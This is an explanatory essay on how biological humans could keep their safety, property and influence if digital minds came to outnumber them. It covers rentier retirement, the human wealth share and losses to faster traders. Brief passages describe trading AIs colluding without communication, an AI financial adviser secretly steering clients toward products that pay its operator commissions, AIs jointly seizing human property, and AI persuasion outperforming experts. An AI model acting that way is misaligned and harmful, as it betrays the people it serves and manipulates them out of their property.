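# Coexistence and the Security of Biological Humans Among Digital Majorities

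## What it means for humans to be outnumbered by digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an AI system built from scratch or a brain emulation (an "em"), a working model made by scanning a particular human brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and researchers disagree about whether any present AI system counts as a mind. But some philosophers, economists and legal scholars think that digital minds could one day greatly outnumber biological humans, a situation called a digital majority, and that many of these minds would also think faster and better than people do. In their work on coexistence, they consider what would then keep humans alive, in possession of their property, and able to influence how they are governed.

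### How a digital majority could arise

Much of the argument goes back to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which starts from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise, while a copied digital mind starts out as an adult with all its skills. If each copy earns more than its hardware costs, the surplus can pay for more hardware, and the population can grow exponentially until it meets some other limit, such as natural resources.

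Lower running costs also favor a digital majority. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity, while a person needs food, housing, transport and medical care. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy budget that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold difference. If owners keep adding cheaply copied digital workers until a worker's pay only just covers the cost of running it, that pay may be too low for a human to live on.

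Digital minds may also think much faster than people. The speed ratio is the number of years a digital mind experiences in one calendar year. Computer chips run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. They also cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. On that estimate, the same hardware could run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind at a thousand times human speed.

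A high speed ratio is a problem for anyone who depends on stable institutions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman consider what happens if wars, revolutions and uncompensated seizures of property remain as frequent as they have been historically, but in digital time. If one such upheaval occurs per century of experienced time and the speed ratio is 1,000, a person who lives 80 calendar years would live through 80,000 years of digital history and about 800 upheavals. A constitution that held for 250 digital years would last three calendar months. This calculation assumes that political change speeds up as much as thought does. Some of its causes depend on physical work, such as digging mines or moving armies, which would speed up less, but even a small fraction of 800 upheavals would be a lot for one lifetime.

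### Safety, property and influence

Humans in this position could lose their physical safety, their property or their political influence. People already have some of these without the others. A foreign resident may own a house and have full police protection but no vote in national elections, and a citizen with no savings can vote but would have nothing to live on if wages disappeared. Shulman and Bostrom's examples of minorities that societies protect at some expense include white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Humans could end up like the rhinos, which have guards but no property, or like the royals, who have great wealth but stay out of party politics.

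Losing one of the three can put the others at risk. Shulman and Bostrom observe that under ordinary democratic principles, an enormous digital supermajority would be entitled to political control, including control of welfare payments and the property system. Humans without influence would then own only what the majority allowed, and without property they might starve. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that in a world where human labor has lost its value, people live off capital or off charity from governments or private donors.

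Equal treatment does not guarantee humans' security either, even if nobody attacks them or singles them out. Suppose a government pays every mind the same basic income and digital minds multiply quickly. The budget runs short, and the payment falls toward the cost of running a digital mind, which is less than the cost of feeding a person.

### Three ways of dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

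- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Digital minds get 100%.
- (C) Digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

The digital minds in question are "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, therefore prefers (B). If these minds' well-being rises in proportion to their resources, (C) is about 99.99% as good.

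Shulman and Bostrom suggest that (C) may also be more than 90% as desirable as (A) from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the 0.01% held by humans would be worth 100 times all of today's wealth, and if the human population stayed the same, each person would be on average 100 times richer.

How that compares with being a million times richer depends on how fast extra wealth stops mattering. If every tenfold increase is worth the same to a person, (C) delivers only a third of the gain, because it brings two such increases and (A) brings six. If satisfaction instead levels off toward a ceiling, for instance as 1 − 1/*w*, where *w* is wealth as a multiple of today's, (C) delivers 99% of the gain. The 90% figure therefore holds only if human wants are close to satiable. That seems fair for health,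 comfort and long life, but it is less obvious for people who want status or a say in what happens to the other 99.99% of resources, since (C) divides resources and leaves open who governs.

The 0.01% is an illustration, and Bostrom and Shulman consider other floors in their later paper. They think there is a plausible case for giving everyone at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which totals 0.0008% for eight billion people. They also see a weaker case for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10%.

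Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that (C) is easier to describe than to maintain. It looks attractive in advance, when nobody knows who will end up with the power or which moral theory is right, but it is difficult to stop one side from overriding the other's interests afterwards. Humans might have more power early on and choose (A). Later the digital minds would have more, and they could move from (C) to (B) whenever they liked. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Taking the human share would enlarge the digital minds' holdings by only about 0.01%, but in the millionfold economy that share would still be 100 times the wealth of the present world. If taking it required almost no effort or risk, somebody among a large and varied population of minds might want it. The protection would also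 have to survive each new generation of minds, and generations could be short.

Shulman and Bostrom also see a moral difficulty. Keeping the deal might require limiting how fast digital minds copy themselves, limiting the votes of copies, or building minds that favor human privileges. They ask whether people would accept similar rules for humans in similar circumstances. They think people would probably accept limits on copying, since a society in which anyone could make unlimited duplicates of themselves would soon change its election law. They are less sure about shaping a new mind's preferences so that it consents.

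### Where things stand in late 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Will, Mitch and colleagues in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, an issue of a newsletter on digital minds. The same issue reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to design its own successor unaided.

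People disagree about whether such systems experience anything. The biologist Richard Dawkins declared Claude conscious after three days of conversation with it. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin puts the chance that current systems are conscious at about 1%. The answer matters a great deal for what humans would owe digital minds, but less for human security, because a system with no inner life could still outbid people for land or overpower them.

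Brain emulation is much further behind. In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston objected that the company had combined existing brain and body models, and that the body model drives the behavior more than the brain's wiring does. Eon aims to emulate a mouse next.

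AI systems cannot legally own anything. They are the property of the companies that create them and have neither rights nor duties, as Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. To own property, a system would need legal personhood, the capacity to bear rights and duties. Corporations have legal personhood, so they can own assets, sign contracts and be held liable for harms, but they cannot vote.

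Since 2022, lawmakers in twelve American states have introduced bills that would deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. A commentary on a pending proposal, *Ohio House Bill 469*, quotes a clause that would bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would assign whatever they produce to the person responsible for them. The commentary also raises the question of how Ohio would treat a corporation from another state that lets an AI serve in its management. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported a similar plan in September.

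On paper, these rules keep all wealth in human hands. It is uncertain how long they will last or how far they will reach. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called for a worldwide ban on AI personhood but predicts that some countries will probably grant it within five years. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to frontier systems would be disastrous.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports the fullest set of expert forecasts, from a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people, most of them researchers on AI, digital minds or philosophy. The survey defined digital minds narrowly, as computer systems that have subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and put the chance that someone will have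 created one at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be conscious in principle, but gave a 50% chance that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system and a 15% chance that it would be a brain simulation.

Caviola and Saad then asked how quickly the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans, assuming the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040.

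| Welfare capacity equal to | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, without "never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

A trillion is more than a hundred times the present human population. The question was about welfare capacity, not headcount, but most respondents doubted that beings with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first decade, so most of the growth they expected must come from an increase in the number of digital minds. The mean times are long because a small group expected a much slower rise. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, and the breakdown by field partly supports this. AI researchers and digital minds researchers gave medians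 of about 50% for digital minds by 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15%.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, leaves consciousness aside and counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. There could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimates span several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects most to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters in the median case, and thinks the number of people who want them will limit the total more than computing power will. Since there are about eight billion humans, billions of digital minds could mean rough parity, and digital minds would be an overwhelming majority by 2050 only in one of Shiller's higher scenarios.

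Outnumbering humans would not immediately give digital minds the vote. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of their creation, but only limited support for full civil rights. Preparation is also limited. Caviola and Austin Smith, who interviewed 29 experts between February and April 2026 for *Digital minds governance*, wrote that the subject "barely exists as a field."

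### The main disagreement

Writers on coexistence disagree about what, if anything, would make a digital majority keep a bargain with humans. Hanson, who expects people to retire on their investments, and Guive Assadi, who would let AIs own property too, trust shared law. They argue that digital minds relying on the same titles and courts as humans would endanger their own holdings by voiding human ones. Salib and Goldstein trust trade. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harms, so that both sides come to gain more from continued exchange than from a fight, and they think humans may have something worth selling for longer than many expect. Bostrom and Shulman look to deliberate design, with AI enforcing the institutions and most digital minds made to want to uphold them. Others doubt that human claims would last at all. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares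 them to an index card with "I OWN YOU" on it in crayon, waved at the sea. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, mocks faith in permanent human property as a comfort for people who have given up on the value of their labor. Mowshowitz, who quotes them both, adds that respect for property might not save humans anyway, since AIs allowed to own capital would invest it better and end up with nearly all of it. AIs might also agree among themselves to take what humans had left while honoring one another's titles, which he says has often happened to groups that were rich and weak. Much of the dispute is about whether digital minds could exclude humans from the property system without making it less safe for themselves.

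## Humans as retirees living off investments

If digital minds respect human property, people whose labor has lost its value could live as rentiers, supported by income from property instead of paid work. Robin Hanson has written about such a future since 1994 and compares it to retirement.

### Hanson's scenario

Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulations ("ems") arrive before anyone can write a human-level AI from scratch. In his scenario, employers copy the ems that do each job best, the em population grows faster than the economy, and wages fall to about the cost of running an em, which is too little for most humans to live on. In his 2017 talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says that humans must then retire "at once, for good."

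Humans would retire rich on average, because they start out owning all the capital in an economy that grows very fast. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that this economy could double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, $1,000 in a fund that kept pace would become about $4.1 million in a year.

Humans could collect part of this growth by lending. As Hanson explained in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), a new copy needs hardware to run on and may have no savings, so it borrows the money and repays it out of its wages. People who own shares in the lenders can stop working and still get richer. This works only if courts enforce the loans and people hold a broad mix of assets before their wages fall. Hanson advises readers to diversify early, and suggests letting workers swap a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They may have some time to do so, because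 in the growth model of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages, and wages drop only later, when machines mostly replace workers instead of helping them.

In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among very capable robots to having to choose a new country to live in. A worker would look for a place where people value their skills. A retiree cares less about that, but still wants familiar people, low prices and safety from theft. Hanson thinks his students, who said they wanted future robots to be weak, made the same mistake as someone choosing a country because its inhabitants are short, stupid and sickly. On this view, it matters much more to retirees that their neighbors obey a shared law, which also protects the neighbors' property, than what else those neighbors value.

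The comparison assumes that the retiree has savings. Hanson says in the talk that most people today own little besides their ability to work, and that without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement they "may starve." He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so people should prepare before clear signs appear. He also thinks the em era may last only a year or two of calendar time and says he does not know what would follow, but a human retiree would need to live off investments for decades.

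The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, objects to Hanson's description of these humans as marginalized. Caplan argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginal, because they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. Caplan also finds monthly doubling of the economy incredible, given bottlenecks such as zoning and natural resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Slower growth would probably mean lower returns, which would make retirement much harder for small savers. Living on $20,000 a year from returns alone requires $400,000 at a 5% return, but about $67,000 at 30%.

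### Who would own the capital

In Hanson's scenario, humans get rich collectively, but some would own far more than others. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. An extra hammer is of little use without another worker to swing it, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. Capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries.

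Full automation would remove this brake, because robots can put capital to use without human workers. A standard production function shows the difference. Let output be

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is capital, L is labor and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. Capital's share of income is then K^ρ/(K^ρ + L^ρ). Start with K = L, so that the share is one half, and multiply capital by 100. If ρ = −0.5, capital and labor need each other, and capital's share drops to 9%. If ρ = 0.5, capital can largely stand in for labor, and its share rises to 91% and continues toward 100% as more capital accumulates. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also expects the capital share to approach 100%, at which point the distribution of capital alone determines the distribution of income before tax.

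That distribution is very unequal. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock at all. About a quarter have no wealth, or owe more than they own.

People whose main asset is a house may not do much better. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is a poor way to share in an automated boom. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want it. Most of its value comes from the building and its proximity to other people, with little from the land. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house does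 matter more for security than its investment return suggests, since its owner pays no rent, but owners would still need money for food, power and medical care.

The rich may also earn higher returns. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Economists mostly attribute the rise to intangible assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value. An investor with a billion-dollar stake can easily pay experts to examine a company, but the fee would use up a small saver's whole investment. Better AI analysts could narrow this gap. Small savers also get some exposure through public companies that own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Trammell and Patel doubt the gap will close entirely.

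Today, people without capital can catch up by working. The young save out of their wages, and poor countries import equipment that makes their workers more productive. Full automation would close both routes. A child's wealth would depend on gifts and inheritance, and countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Few countries could rely on oil and minerals to catch up, since natural resources account for only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of the developing world's supply.

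Even an equal basic income would not keep people equal for long. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and a thousandfold return on investments in the first year. Someone who invests half the income has $25 million at the start of the second year, while someone who spends it all is waiting for the next $50,000.

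A milder version of the problem appears while people still earn wages. In one scenario modeled in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without automation.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more hopeful in *Life after work*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labor as soon as possible. They argue that even small holdings will probably pay for a comfortable retirement because the world will be so much richer. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up 6% of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They admit that people with negligible capital might starve, but consider the risk small in rich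 democracies, where they expect welfare spending to keep growing. The comparison depends on citizens controlling the state, and a human minority might not control it.

Some people without capital could still find work serving other humans. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson expects people to keep preferring human art, podcasts and partners, and to pay for them. But unless digital minds are also customers, such work only moves money between humans.

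### How the human share changes

The human share is the fraction of all wealth that biological humans own. Suppose they earn a yearly return *r* on their wealth and spend a fraction *c* of it, so that it grows at the rate *r* − *c*. If all wealth, including theirs, grows at the rate *g*, then a share that starts at *s*₀ changes according to

s(t) = s₀·exp((r − c − g)t)

where *t* is time in years. The formula leaves out wages, taxes and gifts.

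If *g* is 30% and humans earn 30% and spend 3%, their share halves every 23 years while their wealth grows 27% a year. If they earn only 20%, their share halves in about five years and their wealth still grows 17% a year. At that rate, a share that started near 100% would fall to the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's example in about 70 years, when humans would be roughly 170,000 times as rich as at the start. In 1994 Hanson advised people to get used to the prospect of leaving descendants who are rich but hold a declining fraction of the total. If the human share declines this way, Caplan's point about foragers who own 90% of everything would hold only for the early years.

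At the growth rates in Hanson's book, living expenses barely reduce humans' share of wealth. If the economy doubles every month, *g* is about 830% a year, and humans who match the market and spend 3% of their wealth a year still have 94% of their original share after two years. Lower returns reduce their share much more. If humans earn nine-tenths of the growth rate and still spend 3%, they keep about 18% of their original share after two years, although their wealth has grown about three-million-fold.

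A falling share of wealth is also easier to live with while the economy grows, but growth has physical limits. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, calculates that productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the return on investments (*r*) and the growth rate (*g*) both fell to 2% and humans kept spending 3% of their wealth each year, their wealth would shrink in absolute terms by 1% a year.

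### Whether AIs would end up with the capital

As long as only humans can own property, they hold 100% of the wealth, and their spending cannot reduce that share. Trammell and Patel mostly assume that only humans will own property, and they worry about which humans end up rich. Mowshowitz objects that they consider charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but leave out AIs, which he expects to end up with nearly all the capital if they can own any. He also doubts that a ban on AI ownership would work, since AIs that cannot hold property would have great difficulty operating and transacting.

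Trammell and Patel's account of who will "inherit the earth" supports him. They expect the winners to be those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves to keep doing so. Humans start out richer, but an AI could be better at all the rest. Trammell and Patel also say that everyone with a given budget will eventually get equally good AI investment advice, which would bring human returns close to the market's. But people would still have to spend some of their wealth on living. If AIs earn the same return and reinvest nearly everything, the human share keeps falling at about the rate *c*, halving every 23 years as in the first example. AIs have running costs too, so the advantage goes to those that spend only on things that earn the money back.

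Even with advice, humans may not match the market. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that humans would probably lose their position even if they started out with all the capital and the rule of law survived. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital before the Industrial Revolution and then lost its dominance to factory owners. Index funds would not let humans share fully in the growth, he argues, because they mostly track large existing companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Some new companies need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains. If the founders are AIs, those gains never reach human investors, and losing trades to faster minds would lower human returns further.

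A reader of the essay replied that the outcome depends on whether AIs are loyal. If every AI that founded or managed a company worked for the humans whose money it used, humans would have no disadvantage in information and could keep most of the capital. I find this the strongest reply to Mowshowitz, but loyalty would close only the gap in returns, and humans would still have to spend less than they earned.

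### What a small share would buy

Hanson's retiree wanted low prices as well as safe neighbors. Automation should make manufactured goods very cheap, and Mowshowitz thinks that in such a rich world a very small tax, or private charity, could keep every existing human in great comfort. Food may be different, because growing it takes land and energy that digital minds could also use. Barnett describes a future in which so many AIs need room for their hardware that they bid up the price of land, and humans can no longer feed themselves on their wages. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity instead, but expensive food would also reduce what dividends can buy.

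In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), the economist Anton Korinek similarly worries that machines or enhanced humans will command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. In the model in Korinek (2018), humans and machines live off the same output, which they produce with their labor and a fixed resource such as land or energy.

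Barnett's production function makes it possible to check how far a tiny share would go. Output is

Y = A·L^a·K^b·N^n

where A is technology, L is labor (human and artificial), K is capital, N is land and the three exponents add up to 1. Each input then earns a share of income equal to its exponent, so Trammell and Patel's figure of about 5% for natural resources gives *n* = 0.05. Now multiply labor and capital by a million, and leave land and technology unchanged. Output rises about 500,000-fold, and so does the rent on an acre, while wages and the return on a unit of capital fall by half. If the human share of income has meanwhile dropped from 100% to 0.01%, humans together still receive 50 times their original income.

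The amount of food this buys depends on how much of the cost of food is rent for land. If growers always spend the same fraction of their costs on rent, the results are:

| Rent as a share of the cost of food | Rise in the price of food | Food that human income could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8-fold | 6 times the original amount |
| 33% | 50-fold | The original amount |
| 50% | 500-fold | One-tenth of the original amount |

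So a tiny share of a huge total can buy plenty of computers but not enough food. Better technology would help, and growers facing such high land rents would try hard to use less land, for instance by stacking crops indoors, although that takes more energy. Hanson's scenario also puts less pressure on farmland than Barnett's, because his ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. In 1994 he suggested that a single high-rise with enough power and cooling could house billions of them.

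Humans would be safer from rising prices if they owned the land and energy supplies that feed them. Alexander expects anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, to rise enormously in value if the population multiplies and spreads through space. Trammell and Patel think the share of income going to natural resources would approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories had filled the world, though perhaps not for a long time. For this purpose, the Montana pasture is a much better asset than the house. A family with enough farmland can keep feeding itself however high land prices rise. But it would have to keep refusing buyers who want the site for computers, and any tax on the land's market value would have to be low enough to pay from farming.

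## Slow human investors in markets run by faster minds

People who retire on their investments need to earn close to the market's return, because the human share shrinks faster with each percentage point they fall short. They would have to earn it by trading with minds that read the news sooner and understand it better. Small investors already trade against professionals and fast computers, and economists have measured what that costs them.

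### How a slower trader loses money

Suppose Ana owns a share worth $100 and offers it on an exchange for $101. Good news then raises its value to $105. A faster trader sees the news first and buys at $101, so Ana misses out on $4. If the news is bad instead and the value drops to $95, nobody accepts her offer and she bears the $5 loss. Her order therefore tends to go through when she would rather it did not. Traders call her price stale, and they call buying at it "sniping." A digital mind running 1,000 times faster than Ana would have almost 17 hours of thinking time in the minute she spends reading the news.

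Ana could also lose to better-informed traders in a market where nobody was fast. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarizes a 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In the model, a dealer posts one price for selling and a lower one for buying, knowing that some customers are better informed. Those customers trade only when the dealer's price is wrong in their favor, which economists call adverse selection. The dealer covers the losses by widening the gap between the two prices, at the expense of every other customer.

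For example, take a share that is worth either $110 or $90, with equal probability. Some customers know which, and they buy or sell accordingly. The rest know nothing and buy or sell at random. If 20% are informed, a customer will buy with a probability of 60% when the share is worth $110 (the informed 20%, plus half of the other 80%) and 40% when it is worth $90. A request to buy therefore raises the chance that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, and the dealer breaks even by charging 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. By the same reasoning, the dealer pays sellers $98. More informed customers mean worse prices for everyone else:

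| Informed customers | Dealer sells at | Dealer buys at | Average loss per trade for an uninformed customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $102 | $98 | $2 |
| 50% | $105 | $95 | $5 |
| 80% | $108 | $92 | $8 |

The informed customers gain what the others lose. In the top row, over 100 trades, the 20 informed customers gain $8 each and the other 80 lose $2 each. Digital minds could push a market toward the bottom row, where a person who bought a share and soon sold it would lose $16.

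### What speed and information have cost investors

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured sniping on the London Stock Exchange. They obtained all the messages between traders and the exchange about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, but these messages included them, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

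Traders raced about 537 times a day over shares in each of the 100 largest companies, or roughly once a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that races in the world's share markets are worth around $5 billion a year in total.

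Greater speed would not end these races. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so even if every trader reacted to public news at the same instant, one would still come first and take the profit. The cost to an ordinary investor is small, though, at about 0.005%, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and the move from human to electronic trading has lowered the total cost of buying and selling shares since the 1990s.

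Poorly informed trading has cost people much more. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used a record of every investor's trades in Taiwan. Trading lowered individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their losses equaled 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 points a year. Almost all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price that somebody else has posted. These investors were like the uninformed customers in the example, and few lost money the way Ana did.

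A penalty of that size would make the human share of wealth halve in about 10 years instead of 23, if retired humans spent 3% of their wealth a year and otherwise matched the market.

### How today's AI traders perform

The firms that win speed races already use machines, but AI agents built on language models have not shown much skill at trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of agents on cryptocurrency markets. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for three weeks, and 16% finished with a profit. In one hour, 1,544 of them bought the same token.

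The second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices, and did worse than human amateurs on the same market. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of the humans. The agents typically borrowed to make their bets five times larger, regardless of how much the price was swinging. Barton and colleagues run the platform, so they had little reason to make it look bad. Most of the agents used Qwen models, which are not the strongest available, but when the researchers replayed 416 trading decisions with leading models, none chose measurably better than the others.

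*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund that tracks large American companies gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed backup rules during that time, so its gains are not evidence that language models can pick shares. It also had a larger drop than the fund.

AI traders could still harm other investors without being especially clever. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that they pick up human investors' habits from their training data and produce price bubbles of their own. Aldridge describes a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learned by trial and error ended up colluding without communicating or agreeing on anything. Each reacted less strongly to its information than it would have in full competition, which kept all their profits high. A law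 against price-fixing agreements might not cover this kind of collusion.

### Buying and holding an index fund

Humans can avoid most of these losses by trading very little. In UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, Barber advises investors to buy diversified, low-cost funds and keep them. An index fund diversifies by holding a small slice of every company on a list, such as the 500 largest in the United States.

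Slow investors can defend themselves by holding an index fund. Shareholders as a group earn what their companies return, and the fund earns the average. Traders who beat that average do so at the expense of other traders, so people who rarely trade lose little to them. Well-informed traders also help index investors, because their trading moves prices closer to what shares are worth.

The defense works even at the bad prices in the bottom row of the table. Somebody who buys at $108 and sells at $92 thirty years later loses about 0.5% a year to the dealer. Buying and selling at those prices every year would cost about 15% a year. A retiree who sells 3% of a portfolio each year for living expenses, at 8% less than the shares are worth, loses 0.24% of the portfolio a year. The fund also has to trade when companies join or leave the list, often on dates that everybody knows in advance, but these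 trades involve only a small part of its holdings.

### How shareholders lose without trading

An index fund protects people from their own bad trades, but much less from the managers of the companies it owns. Those managers can move value away from shareholders who never trade.

One way to take money from existing shareholders is to sell new shares too cheaply. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and its managers sell another 100 million to their friends for $50 each. The company is now worth $15 billion, including the $5 billion from the sale, so each of its 200 million shares is worth $75 and the old shareholders have lost a quarter of their money. If the friends had paid $100, each old share would still be worth $100, although it would represent half as much of the company. Dilution therefore makes shareholders poorer only when new shares are sold for less than they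 are worth, which may be hard to judge for a company whose value lies in technology that few humans understand.

Managers can also divert profits, for instance by having the company overpay a supplier they own. If they took 2% of the company's value each year, shareholders would have half as much after 35 years as under honest management. Digital managers could do this through contracts too long and numerous for any person to read. At a speed ratio of 1,000, they would have a thousand years of experience between annual meetings.

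Human shareholders would have some allies in the digital minds that owned the same shares, who would lose just as much per share and could read the contracts. This protection would be weaker if most of the other shares belonged to the managers, or if humans held a separate class of shares with fewer rights.

Index investors also miss the growth of private companies, and Trammell and Patel give a further reason to expect more companies to be private. Companies accept the expense of going public to reach a much larger pool of investors. If a few owners held nearly all wealth, access to everybody else's savings would not justify that expense. If private companies, which now hold 19% of American corporate capital, grew by 40% a year while public ones grew by 20%, all companies together would grow by 23.8%, and index investors would fall behind by 3.8 percentage points a year. That is as much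 as the Taiwanese lost by trading, and the gap would widen as private companies became a larger part of the total.

### Advisers whose loyalty clients cannot check

People could hire AI advisers to watch managers and find better investments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report that 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. It is unclear whether this helps small investors catch up. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study which found that amateurs' trades moved closer to an AI's reading of company earnings calls after ChatGPT came out, which suggests the gap is narrowing. But another study it reviews found that the most sophisticated funds gained the most from AI.

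Clients also need to know whom the adviser is working for. Suppose it steers a client into investments that earn one percentage point less a year but pay a commission to the company that runs the adviser. After 40 years, the client would have about a third less money. The client would struggle to notice, because luck makes most portfolios do better or worse than the market in any given year. If luck typically accounts for 5 points a year in either direction, the shortfall would be twice the likely error in measuring it only after about 100 years of results.

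A second AI could check the first one's advice. But Aldridge points out that agents with the same underlying model or similar training data may make the same errors, and the client could not easily tell whether two advisers were independent.

### Persuasion and fraud

People can also lose property by agreeing to hand it over. Americans reported losing $4.57 billion to investment scams in 2023, 38% more than the year before, according to *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026). In the same study, AI systems warned about fraud more consistently than ordinary people giving advice in the same role.

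However, AI is very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is more worrying for property owners because people gave away real money.

Slow, hidden persuasion seems to work less well than open persuasion, at least so far. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If the same is true of financial decisions, an open sales pitch is the greater danger, though it is also easier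 to regulate because the customer knows it is happening.

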